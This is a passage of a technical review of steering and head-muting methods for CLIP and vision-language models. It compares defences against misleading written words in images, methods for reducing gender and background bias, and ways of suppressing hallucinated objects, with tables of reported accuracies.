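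Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues tested a range of steering strengths with and without this gate, and also compared methods under the same limits. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, could rise by at most 5%, and accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions, could fall by at most 3%. The table shows the share of toxic completions when steering added a mean difference.

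| Model | No steering | Fixed strength | With DSAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 25.5% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 18.5% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.4% | 14.2% | 9.8% |

On Gemma-2-2B, the gate also reduced the damage. Perplexity was 14.8 with the gate and 15.5 at a fixed strength, and MMLU accuracy was almost identical.

A demonstration closer to suppressing an object steered a language model away from bananas. Adding the mean difference at a fixed strength of 1 made the model continue the opening of an ordinary fairy tale with text about programming, and it still mentioned bananas when given the banana prompt. With the gate and a strength of 2, the model continued the fairy tale normally. It also stopped mentioning bananas on the banana prompt, but its continuation drifted to text files. The gate can thus protect unrelated inputs while the edit still spoils the model's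 output on the inputs it targets.

They also tested the gate on an image generator, trying to blur images only when the prompt mentioned a chosen object. The gate mostly left other images unblurred but usually failed to confine the blur to the object. They did not test vision-language models. The method needs a classifier that can recognise the concept. If the classifier has learned nothing, g is around 0.5 everywhere and the method amounts to ordinary steering at half strength.

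Two of the vision studies have their own gates. Hasanov and colleagues compute a gate for each question from the autoencoder features linked to abstention. With their settings, the gate is 0.88 when these features are at their average for unanswerable training questions and 0.12 when they are at their average for answerable ones. The gate multiplies the steering strength, so a nominal strength of 5 becomes about 4.4 in the first case and 0.6 in the second.

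Liu and colleagues decide separately for each attention head whether to intervene. They measure the length of the vector the head adds to the class token, and intervene only if it exceeds the average for text-free images by more than θ standard deviations. If these lengths were normally distributed and θ were 2, they would intervene on a given head for about 2.3% of text-free images. They report that this method keeps the protection against written words with almost no loss of clean accuracy. However, harmless images that contain text, such as a photograph of a street sign, could trigger the intervention just as an attack does.

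### How common does the unwanted concept have to be?

Even a small clean cost can outweigh a large gain if few images contain the unwanted concept. Suppose that steering raises accuracy by G points on affected images and lowers it by C points on all others. If a share p of images is affected, overall accuracy changes by

p · G − (1 − p) · C

This is positive when

p > C / (G + C)

The break-even shares here are simple arithmetic, not findings of any of these studies. If steering gains 15.7 points of accuracy on affected images and loses 0.4 on clean ones, which are typical sizes for defences of CLIP against written words, it raises overall accuracy when more than about 2.5% of images are affected. With a gain of 14.8 and a loss of 1.0, the share rises to about 6.3%, mostly because of the larger loss on clean images. For Liu and colleagues' result on ViT-bigG/14, with a gain of 12.8 and a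 loss of 3.3, it is about 20%.

A 0.4-point drop in clean accuracy is also hard to measure. If steering changes whether the answer is correct on 2% of clean images, a test with 5,000 images has a standard error of about √(0.02/5,000), or 0.2 points. The true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 0.8 points, and the break-even share anywhere from 0 to 4.8%. With 1,000 images, the standard error would be about 0.45 points, which is larger than the drop.

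The calculation treats all errors as equally bad. If an error on an attacked image does k times as much harm as one on a clean image, the break-even share becomes C / (kG + C). With k = 10, the break-even share in the first example is only about 0.25% of images. An attacker can also choose when to attack, so the frequency of misleading text in ordinary photographs may be a poor measure of the risk.

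Gating lowers the threshold too. If the gate opens on a share a of affected images and a share f of clean ones, and the gain and cost shrink in proportion, the break-even share is

f · C / (a · G + f · C)

With a gain of 14.8, a loss of 1.0, a = 90% and f = 5%, the break-even rate falls from 6.3% to about 0.4%. However, steering may be especially likely to cause errors on the images where the gate opens by mistake. If the concept is written words, these will include photographs of shop signs, labels and other objects that the text helps to identify. The clean test set needs a realistic share of such images, or the measured C will be too low.

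## How well can CLIP be made to ignore written words?

The best defences recover more than half of the accuracy that CLIP loses to misleading text, and most lower accuracy on images without such text by less than one percentage point. Researchers test them on ordinary images with words added by computer and on photographs of objects with a misleading word on a tag or sticky note. The largest set of photographs, RTA-100, has 1,000 images. The other two commonly used sets have fewer than 200 each, so differences of a few points on them mean little.

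### A learned projection and a learned prefix

Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, looked for a part of CLIP's final embedding that represents objects but not spelling. They had some reason to expect one, because CLIP ViT-B/32 can read letters that have no meaning. Given an image of a nonsense string, it picked the matching string out of 20,000 in 62% of cases.

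Their method multiplies image and caption embeddings by a learned matrix W, which reduces 512 numbers to 256. Training pulled together the embeddings of a photograph with and without an added string, and pushed apart embeddings that match only because of the string. Another term in the loss,

‖I − WWᵀ‖

keeps the rows of W close to perpendicular and of length 1. Without this term, accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell to 12.9%.

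With the projection, accuracy on photographs with added words rose from 33.0% to 40.6%, but accuracy on the originals fell from 56.7% to 50.4%. The share of photographs that CLIP could match to the text of the real word written on them fell from 62.6% to 0.2%. Some trace of the words remained, because CLIP still matched a photograph to an image of the same word in 9.1% of cases, far above chance with about 20,000 words to choose from.

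Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, changed the captions and left the image encoder alone. They inserted one learned token before each class name and trained only that token's vector, using the loss

L = L_defence + 3 · L_identity

L_defence penalises wrong answers on images with misleading words. L_identity penalises any change the prefix makes to predictions on ordinary images. The method edits an input to the text encoder, and the image embedding still contains the written word, so this is not activation steering. But it is a useful baseline for steering methods because it reduces clean accuracy so little.

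Azuma and Matsui compared both methods on ViT-B/32. They also tested PAINT, which fine-tunes the image encoder on attacked images and then averages its weights with the original ones. PAINT is also the name of a test set of 110 photographs that the same researchers published.

| Defence | Ten ordinary datasets | Same datasets with added words | Three photographed attack sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 34.6% | 46.8% |
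| Learned projection | 49.5% | 37.4% | 63.6% |
| PAINT | 59.6% | 49.9% | 55.0% |
| Defense-Prefix | 60.9% | 44.2% | 64.5% |

The projection lowers accuracy on ordinary images by 12 points. The drop is largest in fine-grained tasks such as recognising car models, where accuracy fell from 58.7% to 40.3%. Its good average on photographed attacks depends on the test set that its creators collected, where it scored 77.8% and the prefix scored 71.9%. The prefix did better on the other two sets, by 8.2 points on PAINT and 0.4 on RTA-100.

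### Switching off autoencoder features

Joseph and colleagues set 495 of 49,152 sparse autoencoder features to zero after the last layer of ViT-B/32. Only a rescaling and one matrix multiplication follow, so no later layer can restore the word. This edit comes almost as late as the learned projection, but it lowered accuracy on clean ImageNet images by only 0.7 points, compared with 6 to 8 points for the projection. Much of the difference is probably because the edit removes only the text features that fire on a given image, while the projection deletes the same 256 dimensions from every image.

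| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
| Autoencoder features | 72% | 67% | 79% |
| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

The paper's abstract claims state-of-the-art performance against typographic attacks. The autoencoder method alone achieved this only on PAINT, where it beat the prefix by one point, or about one photograph. The claim fits better when the two defences are combined, which is easy because one acts on the image encoder and the other on the captions. Together they beat the prefix alone by 5 points on the Materzyńska set, or about nine photographs, and did about as well as it did on the other two sets.

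These figures are not comparable with those of Azuma and Matsui, who measured 47.2% on RTA-100 for an undefended ViT-B/32, while Joseph and colleagues measured 66%. The two groups may have used differently trained versions of the model or different lists of candidate labels.

### Dyslexify: removing heads that attend to text

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, first looked for where CLIP processes written words. They trained linear probes on the class token at every layer to predict either the object or the word written over it. Information about the object builds up gradually through the network, while information about the word stays low in the early layers and rises sharply in the second half. A probe on the last layer identifies the word with more than 99% accuracy. The attention steps add most of the information about the word, so they searched for the attention heads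 responsible.

They added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and gave each head a score:

T = average over images of (attention to text patches / attention to all patches)

Here "attention" means the weight the class token gives each patch in that head. In ViT-B, a few heads, all in the second half of the network, scored more than two standard deviations above the mean.

Dyslexify then builds a set of heads to remove:

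1. Rank all heads by T and start with the highest.
2. Set the head's contribution to the class token to zero, along with those of all heads already chosen. Measure accuracy on ImageNet-100 training images with and without added words.
3. If accuracy on the images with words does not improve, skip the head. Stop after ten skips in a row.
4. If accuracy on the images without words is now at least 1 point below the original model's, stop. Otherwise keep the head in the set and try the next one.

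The patch tokens still receive the full output of these heads. The search selected 8 heads in ViT-B and 24 to 29 in the four larger models.

Dyslexify raised accuracy on RTA-100 by 11.9 to 16.6 points, depending on the model, and on ImageNet-100 images with added words by 16.7 to 22.1 points. ViT-B scored 74.4% on the ImageNet-100 images without added words and 46.9% with them. Dyslexify raised the second score to 66.8%, recovering 73% of the lost accuracy. For the other models, it recovered between 60% and 73%.

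The 1-point limit on accuracy loss applies only to ImageNet-100, and ViT-L exceeded it on other datasets. Its accuracy fell by 1.74 points on Aircraft, a dataset for identifying aircraft models, and by 1.17 points on Food-101, a set of food photographs. Its accuracy on Aircraft started at only 36.4%, so it lost almost 5% of its correct answers. Aircraft often have an airline's name or a model number painted on them, which may explain the drop, but Hufe and colleagues did not test this, and the three largest models changed by less than 0.4 points. Anyone who uses such a limit should measure clean accuracy on the images that the model will process.

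Defense-Prefix lost 3.42 points on Aircraft with the same model, which was a larger drop. It beat Dyslexify by 22 points on the Materzyńska set, but Dyslexify led by 8.8 points on RTA-100 and 4.5 on PAINT.

Hufe and colleagues also tested Dyslexify on a version of CLIP for skin lesions, using images from one medical dataset to choose the heads. On a separate melanoma test, misleading words lowered accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%. Dyslexify raised it to 81.4% and left accuracy on unaltered images about the same. On BCN20k, which has eight diagnoses, misleading words lowered accuracy from 32.0% to 19.7%, and Dyslexify recovered only about half of the loss.

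A much simpler defence blurs every region of the image where a text detector finds text. It does better on the one attack set used to compare the two defences. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-100 with added words.

| Model | No defence | Dyslexify | Blurred text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 46.9% | 66.8% | 68.5% |
| ViT-L | 51.9% | 72.2% | 75.1% |
| ViT-H | 54.1% | 75.3% | 80.0% |
| ViT-g | 46.7% | 68.8% | 79.6% |
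| ViT-bigG | 61.9% | 78.6% | 80.8% |

Blurring recovers 79% to 90% of the lost accuracy and changes clean accuracy by less than 0.3 points. Combining it with Dyslexify was no better than blurring alone, apart from a gain of 0.02 points on ViT-H. Hufe and colleagues reply that blurring requires running a second model on every image, while Dyslexify adds no computation once the heads are chosen. They also point out that blurring explains nothing about how CLIP works. Both points are fair, but blurring is the better first choice for someone who only wants a robust classifier. It could do worse on handwritten notes, since the comparison used only printed fonts.

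### Choosing heads by what they write

Liu and colleagues argue that attention is a poor guide to what a head does. A head can attend strongly to a text patch and still pass on nothing about the text. Their text attribution score therefore combines attention with content. For a sparse feature of a head's output, let a_j be the attention to token j and g_j the amount of the feature that token j would supply. The token's attribution is

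a_j · (g_j − (a₁g₁ + a₂g₂ + …))

The sum in brackets is the feature's current strength. Suppose a head divides its attention between one text patch (0.6) and one other patch (0.4). If both supply the same amount of the feature, both attributions are zero, although Dyslexify's score would be 0.6. If the text patch supplies 2 and the other patch supplies 1, the current strength is 1.6, and the attributions are 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and 0.4 × (−0.6) = −0.24. The method keeps only positive values, averages them separately over the text patches and the other patches, and divides the text average by the sum of the two averages, which gives a score of 1 in this second case.

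They average this score over each head's features and select heads that stand out within their layer, using a small set of images with added text to set the threshold. With the Clarity Score, they select heads that score more than one standard deviation below the layer's mean. They then mute the selected heads.

The table gives averages over five CLIP models, from ViT-B/16 to ViT-bigG/14. The last column gives results on ImageNet photographs to which an image-editing model added neon signs, billboards, watermarks and other text. "Gated" means that the method determines for each image which of the selected heads to mute.

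| Defence | Clean ImageNet-100 | RTA-100 | Materzyńska set | PAINT | Generated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Dyslexify, rerun | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% | 71.4% |
| Dyslexify, as published | 81.0% | 68.5% | 70.7% | 72.2% | – |
| Clarity | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% | 75.3% |
| Text attribution | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% | 76.7% |
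| Clarity, gated | 81.4% | 67.7% | 76.8% | 68.4% | 74.8% |
| Text attribution, gated | 81.2% | 69.4% | 73.0% | 70.5% | 76.2% |

Text attribution gives the best result on RTA-100, raising accuracy by 15.7 points while lowering accuracy on clean images by 0.4 points. It beats Dyslexify by 4.7 points when Dyslexify is rerun by Liu and colleagues with less data, and by 2.3 points when the comparison uses the figures Hufe and colleagues published. On PAINT, the published Dyslexify figure is the highest. The comparisons on the two small sets are inexact because the number of test photographs seems to differ. The percentages imply that text attribution was scored on 160 and 110 photographs, while the reruns of the older defences used 180 and 103.

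The abstract reports an accuracy loss of up to 1% on clean images. This is true of the averages, but ViT-bigG/14 lost much more when heads were selected by clarity: 2.9 points according to the main text and 3.3 according to the appendix. The appendix figure is the better estimate, because the main text's figure uses only half of the clean images, the other half having been used to calibrate the gate. With text attribution, no model lost more than 0.7 points.

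### Is ranking heads by attention really worse?

Accuracy on RTA-100 for each model gives some support to the criticism of Dyslexify. The Dyslexify column uses its published results.

| Model | No defence | Dyslexify | Clarity | Text attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 56.4% | 68.3% | 66.1% | 68.7% |
| ViT-L/14 | 54.6% | 71.0% | 66.2% | 67.7% |
| ViT-H/14 | 53.4% | 68.3% | 75.2% | 75.6% |
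| ViT-g/14 | 50.2% | 62.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 60.9% | 72.9% | 74.7% | 75.8% |

Dyslexify performs about the same on the smallest model, better on ViT-L/14 and worse on the three largest. Liu and colleagues predicted something like this because they expect searching through heads one at a time to become noisier as models get deeper. But the methods also differ in how they silence a head, how many heads they choose and whether they use labels, so we can't conclude from the table that the ranking is responsible.

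Another, simpler explanation may be that the search left out some heads. Hufe and colleagues list 288 heads for ViT-L, which is 12 in each of its 24 layers, but the model has 16 per layer, or 384 in total. Their totals for the larger models follow the same pattern. This may only be an error in the table, but if the search did leave out a quarter of the heads, that could have weakened Dyslexify on every model except ViT-B.

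Liu and colleagues also say that Dyslexify may rely on correlation rather than causation. They overlook the second half of the algorithm, which selects a head only if removing it improves accuracy under attack. Attention only determines the order in which the search tests heads, though a bad order can still make the search stop before it reaches a useful head.

The direct test would compare each ranking with the measured effect of muting each head. Liu and colleagues did this for their own scores but not for plain attention. As described in the controls section, a simple gradient ratio that needs no sparse features ranked heads about as well as the Clarity Score. It also did better than text attribution on both models tested.

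This weakens the case for training sparse features, at least for defence. It doesn't show whether attention alone would do as well, because the gradient ratio also accounts for what each patch contributes. No one muted a whole group of heads chosen by the gradient ratio, so the accuracy of that defence under attack is unknown.

A practical advantage of the Clarity Score is that it needs neither labels nor images with added text, but it does need a varied set of images for scoring. When Liu and colleagues wrote one of five words on every image in that set, the score's correlation with the measured effects fell from 0.61 to 0.17 on ViT-B/16 and from 0.28 to zero on ViT-H/14. Images with the same word on them get similar CLIP embeddings, so the text features look as if they respond to one kind of object.

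### Deciding image by image

The gate mutes a selected head only if its output is unusually large for that image. Hufe and colleagues had found a similar signal in Dyslexify. In ViT-B, the head with the highest score attends more to the patches when an image contains text, and this attention alone separated images with added words from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.887. Many of the ordinary images with high attention values contained watermarks or copyright notices.

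The value of gating depends on which heads it controls. For heads chosen by clarity, gating recovers 0.9 points of clean accuracy on average but lowers accuracy on RTA-100 by 2.2 points. By the break-even calculation in the previous section, this is worthwhile if fewer than about 29% of images contain misleading words. In ViT-bigG/14, gating cuts the loss of clean accuracy from 3.3 points to 0.4, while accuracy on RTA-100 falls from 74.7% to 70.6%.

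For heads chosen by text attribution, gating raises clean accuracy by only 0.1 points compared with muting them on every image, a gain too small to measure reliably, and it lowers accuracy on RTA-100 by 1.4 points. Gating is therefore worthwhile only if fewer than about 7% of images carry misleading words, and muting the heads on every image is simpler.

### The same idea in generative models

Hufe and colleagues warn that Dyslexify may do little for models such as LLaVA, because it edits only the class token and those models use the patch tokens.

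Liu and colleagues adapted their method to the image encoders of three families of generative models. They trained new sparse features on each encoder and set the output of the selected heads to zero for all tokens. They tested this on RIO-Bench, which *Read or Ignore?* (Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues, 2025) introduced to study both the effect of misleading text and the ability to read text. The next table combines results from the benchmark's three levels of attack, with 9,498 multiple-choice questions in total.

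| Model | No defence | Heads always off | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | 48.7% | 49.4% | 49.7% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 70.1% | 72.1% | 71.6% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 58.2% | 58.2% | 58.2% |

The best gain is 2 points, compared with about 15 in CLIP. Clean accuracy barely changed in any of the three. The improvement on Qwen3-VL is too consistent across questions to be chance, but there is no comparison with random heads on that model, so the improvement doesn't show that the method found the right heads. On Gemma-3, random heads did about as well on the easier questions (see the controls section).

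In InternVL3.5, the gate switched off about two of the nine selected heads on a typical image, and accuracy still did not change. When Liu and colleagues retrained the sparse features, the selected heads also changed. In the deepest layer, only a quarter of the heads selected in either run were selected in both. InternVL3.5's encoder may not have a small group of heads that handles text.

A likely reason for the weak results is that the language model still gets information about the letters from the patches that cover them. An effective edit would probably have to change those patches or act inside the language model.

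### What happens when the text matters

All these defences make CLIP worse at reading, which is a problem if the user needs the text. Hufe and colleagues measured this with IIIT5K, a set of cropped images of words. CLIP had to choose the right word from a short list.

| Model | Original | With Dyslexify | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 55.5% | 25.0% | 30.5 |
| ViT-L | 65.8% | 35.5% | 30.3 |
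| ViT-H | 63.5% | 51.3% | 12.2 |
| ViT-g | 65.1% | 51.4% | 13.7 |
| ViT-bigG | 74.8% | 54.5% | 20.4 |

With longer lists, the losses were 8.6 to 20.5 points. ViT-B gained 12 points on RTA-100 and lost 30.5 on reading. The clean accuracy figures for these defences don't reflect the loss in reading because they come from object recognition, where text seldom helps. Hufe and colleagues conclude that their edited models are unsuitable for any task that benefits from reading. The same may be true of the models in which Liu and colleagues mute heads.

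Waseda and colleagues centre their benchmark on this. It includes questions about the object and questions about the text, on both clean and attacked images. If a mug has a note on it that reads "phone", the correct answer is "mug" for the object and "phone" for the note. A model that ignores all text gets only the second question wrong, while one that relies too heavily on text gets only the first wrong. They report that neither strong generative models nor existing defences handle both kinds of question well.

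Gating by image does not solve this problem, because the image of the mug is the same for both questions and the gate mutes the same heads each time. The decision to mute them has to depend on the question as well. Waseda and colleagues propose training a model to use text selectively. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) takes a related approach, with an image encoder that receives a written instruction along with the image. It reports that baseline models fall to 48.3% accuracy on ImageNet images with misleading words, and that instructing the new encoder to ignore the text makes it more robust. With a different instruction, the same encoder can identify the word instead.

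Both approaches need training, which steering avoids. With CLIP, a user can instead keep the original model for questions about text and apply the edit only when classifying objects. This takes little extra computation with the heads that Liu and colleagues select, because they are all in the last fifth of the layers and the two versions can share the computation in the earlier layers. It works when the user knows in advance which kind of question each image is for, but in a conversation, someone may ask about the mug and the note in the same sentence.

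## Can personal attributes, backgrounds and objects be suppressed?

Steering can make CLIP rely less on a person's gender or hair colour, or on the background behind a bird, but the gains vary widely between models and methods. In generative models, it can keep an object out of the answer, whether or not the object is in the image. Success is harder to define for these targets than for written words, because a person's gender or a foreground object is part of what the image shows, and a user may ask about it.

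### Projecting an attribute out of captions

Chuang and colleagues first measured how far CLIP's captions depend on attributes that should not matter. Of the two captions they used to classify hair colour on CelebA, one had a higher cosine similarity to a caption about a man than to one about a woman (0.83 against 0.78), and the other was closer to the caption about a woman (0.85 against 0.77). CLIP's choice of hair colour can therefore depend partly on the person's gender. The captions for land birds and waterbirds were also each closer to one background than to the other.

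They then projected the attribute out of the class captions. The calibrated version also shrinks the difference between captions that name the same class with different attributes, such as the same bird on land and on water. The table gives accuracy in the worst of four groups, followed by average accuracy. In Waterbirds, the groups are the four combinations of bird type and background. ResNet-50 refers to a version of CLIP with an older type of image encoder.

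| Model and test set | No edit | Plain projection | Calibrated projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 39.6% / 77.3% | 48.1% / 83.6% | 74.0% / 78.7% |
| ResNet-50, CelebA | 75.9% / 82.3% | 61.4% / 86.4% | 82.2% / 84.4% |
| ViT-L/14, Waterbirds | 45.3% / 84.4% | 61.4% / 86.4% | 68.8% / 84.5% |
| ViT-L/14, CelebA | 72.8% / 87.6% | 71.1% / 87.0% | 76.1% / 86.2% |

Calibration raised worst-group accuracy by 3.3 to 34.4 points across all four tests and lowered average accuracy by at most 1.4 points. Plain projection is much less reliable. Its reported results for ResNet-50 on CelebA and ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds are identical, so one set is probably a copying error. The error is more likely in the Waterbirds figures, because a second table in the paper repeats the CelebA ones.

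On Waterbirds, raising the calibration strength, λ, from 200 to 1,000 on ResNet-50 increased worst-group accuracy from 71.8% to 74.0% but lowered average accuracy from 80.8% to 78.7%. On CelebA, both accuracies rose slightly.

Chuang and colleagues emphasise the gap between average and worst-group accuracy, which was 4.7 points for calibrated projection with ResNet-50 on Waterbirds. The best trained method in their comparison, a small network added to CLIP and fitted on labelled images, had a larger gap of 5.7 points but higher accuracy both in the worst group (83.7%) and on average (89.4%). Calibrated projection is therefore useful mainly when there are no labelled images to train on.

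They also tested image search on FairFace, a collection of face photographs labelled by gender, race and age. They searched for people with neutral descriptions such as "smart" and measured how uneven the first 1,000 results were:

MaxSkew = the largest value, over all groups, of log(group's share / equal share)

The measure is zero when groups have equal shares. On ViT-B/32, the edit lowered the gender value from 0.206 to 0.102, so the more common gender's share fell from about 61% to 55%. On ViT-L/14, the gender value barely changed, from 0.206 to 0.200, but the race value fell from 0.768 to 0.461.

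### When the caption mentions the attribute

Hirota, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SANER*, object that projection removes gender even from captions that specify it, such as "a female doctor", where the user wants the word "female" to have an effect. Measurements by Chuang and colleagues support this. They fitted a calibration matrix for image generators on 80 professions and tested it on 20 others. The average distance between the male and female versions of a caption fell from 0.54 to 0.16, so the edit removed most of what the gender word contributed.

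Hirota and colleagues tested projection in Stable Diffusion 2.1, which generates images from CLIP-encoded text. Without projection, every image matched the gender in the prompt. With it, only 58% of the images matched when the prompt said "female" and 79% when it said "male". If the gender word had no effect, the two rates would add up to 100%. They add up to 137%, so some of the gender information survived.

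Projection also only slightly reduced the bias it was meant to remove. When the prompt named only an occupation, the more common gender accounted for about 86% of the images on average without an edit and 83% with projection.

*SANER*'s alternative treats neutral captions differently from captions that mention gender. It adds a small trained network r to CLIP's text encoder, so that a caption embedding z becomes

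h = z + r(z)

For training, Hirota and colleagues took 170,624 images with captions about people and replaced words such as "woman" with "person". One part of the loss penalises the network if the neutral caption is closer to either the female or the male version. Another part keeps the original captions, including their gender words, close to their old embeddings. With this network, every generated image matched the gender in the prompt, and the more common gender's share for neutral prompts fell to about 78%. CLIP ViT-B/16's ImageNet accuracy fell from 65.4% to 65.2%.

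The next table compares the two methods on FairFace searches with the same CLIP model. The figures are MaxSkew values, so lower is better.

| Attribute and type of search | No edit | Projection | SANER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, adjectives | 0.229 | 0.154 | 0.089 |
| Gender, occupations | 0.337 | 0.374 | 0.145 |
| Gender, activities | 0.195 | 0.150 | 0.077 |
| Race, occupations | 0.574 | 0.753 | 0.457 |
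| Age, occupations | 1.211 | 1.128 | 1.126 |

Projection made occupation results more uneven for both gender and race. *SANER* reduced the unevenness in every case, though for age it was hardly better than projection. It needs training, so it is less simple than removing a fixed direction.

### Why captions and images may need separate edits

An edit to captions could increase bias if gender has different directions in captions and in images. Suppose that images of men differ from images of women by (0.6, 0.8) on average, and that the caption for an occupation is (−0.3, 0.5). The caption's score is then higher for men by

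(−0.3 × 0.6) + (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.22

If the gender direction in captions is (1, 0), projecting it out changes the caption to (0, 0.5), and the advantage for men grows to 0.40 because the first component had been offsetting part of the second.

*Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* (Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli, 2024) found evidence that CLIP's image and text embeddings differ in their social biases. It used association tests, which measure, for example, whether embeddings for men are closer to "career" and those for women closer to "family". This association was significant in the image embeddings. In the text embeddings, the significant associations concerned race and the contrast between science and liberal arts. The science association was large in text, but in images it was small, not significant and in the opposite direction.

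They also plotted pairs of photographs, such as a male and a female dancer, and found that their embeddings were often far apart. This is weaker evidence of bias, because two photographs of different people also differ in pose, clothing and background.

Zhang and colleagues argue that changing only the captions, or only the images, makes the two match less well and so lowers accuracy on other tasks. They train a module that estimates the attribute's contribution to each image and caption embedding and subtracts it. The module is trained to make these contributions similar in images and captions, so that removing them doesn't move matching pairs apart. For a single projection, editing the images has the same effect on the dot product as editing the captions, so the case for editing both depends on the two needing different edits.

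Mohsin and colleagues more recently tested projection on the image side. They collected 7,200 face photographs, 200 for each of India's 36 states and territories, and used half of them to fit the edit. In searches for "Indian person", a few states, such as Rajasthan and Tamil Nadu, dominated the results. They report that iterative nullspace projection (INLP) reduced the between-state variance in average similarity to the search text by about 37%.

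On ViT-B/32, accuracy on each of ten general image datasets changed by 0.8 points or less. The evidence of reduced bias is less clear. The paper's table lists a 353.7% reduction for "Indian female" in a measure that can't fall by more than 100%. It lists 78.0% for "Indian person", and dividing that same drop by the final value instead of the original gives 353.7%. Most of the other models show the same pattern, so the table may repeat one result in different forms and cannot show how the effect varies between prompts.

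The classifiers trained for INLP may also have learned something other than people's appearance. Most photographs came from Wikimedia Commons, but for states with too few images there, such as Mizoram and Tripura, some came from a web search. A classifier could partly identify these states by the style of the photographs.

### Hair colour in CelebA and backgrounds in Waterbirds

Joseph and colleagues edited CLIP's image encoder instead of its captions. In their CelebA task, CLIP has to identify gender and hair colour is the misleading cue, the reverse of Chuang and colleagues' task. They selected sparse autoencoder features linked to blond hair, or to a background, and set them to zero in one layer of ViT-B/32. As controls, they did the same with CLIP's own neurons and with random features.

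Their strict rule chooses features for the best overall and worst-group accuracy on validation images. The relaxed rule lets accuracy for other groups fall by up to 4% if it rises for the worst group. For each kind of edit, the table shows the layer and autoencoder with the highest worst-group accuracy on the test images.

| Edit | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, overall | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, overall |
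|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.78% | 92.78% | 22.43% | 68.81% |
| Selected features, strict | 81.11% | 93.61% | 24.61% | 68.99% |
| Selected features, relaxed | 86.67% | 94.72% | 36.60% | 70.07% |
| Neurons, strict | 78.89% | 92.78% | 22.43% | 68.81% |
| Neurons, relaxed | 80.56% | 93.47% | 22.43% | 68.81% |
| Random features, strict | 77.78% | 92.78% | 22.43% | 68.81% |
| Random features, relaxed | 78.89% | 92.92% | 22.59% | 68.83% |

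The paper's main table lists 71.95% as the overall Waterbirds accuracy under the strict rule, but that figure comes from a different autoencoder, which lowered worst-group accuracy to 21.65%. No single edit achieved both 24.61% and 71.95%.

The strict rule's gains amount to few images. The reported percentages are consistent with a worst group of 180 photographs in CelebA and 642 in Waterbirds. If those are the group sizes, the strict rule gained 6 correct answers in CelebA and 14 in Waterbirds, while the relaxed rule gained 16 and 91. Even after the best edit, CLIP gets almost two thirds of the worst group in Waterbirds wrong, whereas guessing between the two possible answers would get about half wrong.

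Choosing the best layer on the test images also exaggerates the gains. For CelebA, Joseph and colleagues report 58 combinations of layer and autoencoder under the strict rule, and their headline figure is the highest of these. However, 40 of the 58 improved worst-group accuracy and none lowered it, so the improvement on CelebA is not only due to picking the best result. The strict result for Waterbirds is much weaker, with 5 of 36 combinations improving and 2 getting worse.

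None of the random edits changed worst-group accuracy on CelebA under the strict rule. The control may be too easy to beat for this to be strong evidence for the selected features. In an autoencoder that keeps 64 of 49,152 features active on each token, the average feature is active on only one token in 768, so switching off random features may change almost nothing.

The comparison with neurons is more informative for CelebA, because removing neurons under the relaxed rule helped, though less than removing features. On Waterbirds, the results for neurons are identical to those of the unedited model at every layer under both rules, probably because the search found no set of neurons worth removing.

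On CelebA, the relaxed rule's best setting had higher overall accuracy than the strict rule's best, even though the relaxed rule allowed accuracy to fall in other groups. With the same layer and autoencoder, the strict rule reached only 78.89% in the worst group and 92.92% overall. A better setting was available but wasn't selected under the strict rule, so results on the validation images did not reliably predict results on the test images.

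Training autoencoders on the task's own images didn't help much either. Those trained on CelebA matched the best general-purpose autoencoders under the strict rule and came close under the relaxed rule. The one trained on Waterbirds made no difference at any layer under the strict rule. Under the relaxed rule it reached 30.22%, compared with 36.60% for an autoencoder trained on ImageNet.

Chuang and colleagues' calibrated captions raised accuracy in the worst Waterbirds group by 23.5 points, although they used the larger ViT-L/14. Editing the captions is also simpler, because it needs no autoencoder. The two approaches haven't been compared on the same model, and one could combine them, as with the defences against written words. Joseph and colleagues did not test whether the edited CLIP could still recognise blond hair or a water background when that was the task, so the wider side effects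 of their edit are unknown.

### Objects that are not in the image

Generative models sometimes describe objects that are not in the image, such as a fork beside a plate when there is no fork. Researchers call this hallucination. Suppressing the object makes the answer more accurate, provided the object really is absent.

Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, remove the object's direction from the image tokens inside the language model. They obtain this direction, t, from the language model's internal representation of the object's name. For every image token x with a positive component along t, they compute

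x′ = x − α · [(x · t) / ‖t‖²] · t

where α scales the projection. Tokens with a negative component stay as they are. To find likely hallucinations, they apply the language model's output layer to the image tokens and check how strongly any token predicts the object's name. Objects that are really present tend to get higher scores.

The formula works the same way on a real fork as on an imaginary one, so keeping real objects in the description depends on accurate detection. A small or partly hidden fork might get a low score and disappear from the description. In Theodoridis and colleagues' driving experiments, steering did remove real pedestrians and barrels from descriptions.

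*Nullu* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) does not target a particular object. The method gives a model the same image with a truthful description and with a hallucinated one, and subtracts the activations. A singular value decomposition then finds the few directions that account for most of these differences. If these directions are the columns of V, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, *Nullu* replaces a weight matrix W with

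W′ = (I − VVᵀ)W

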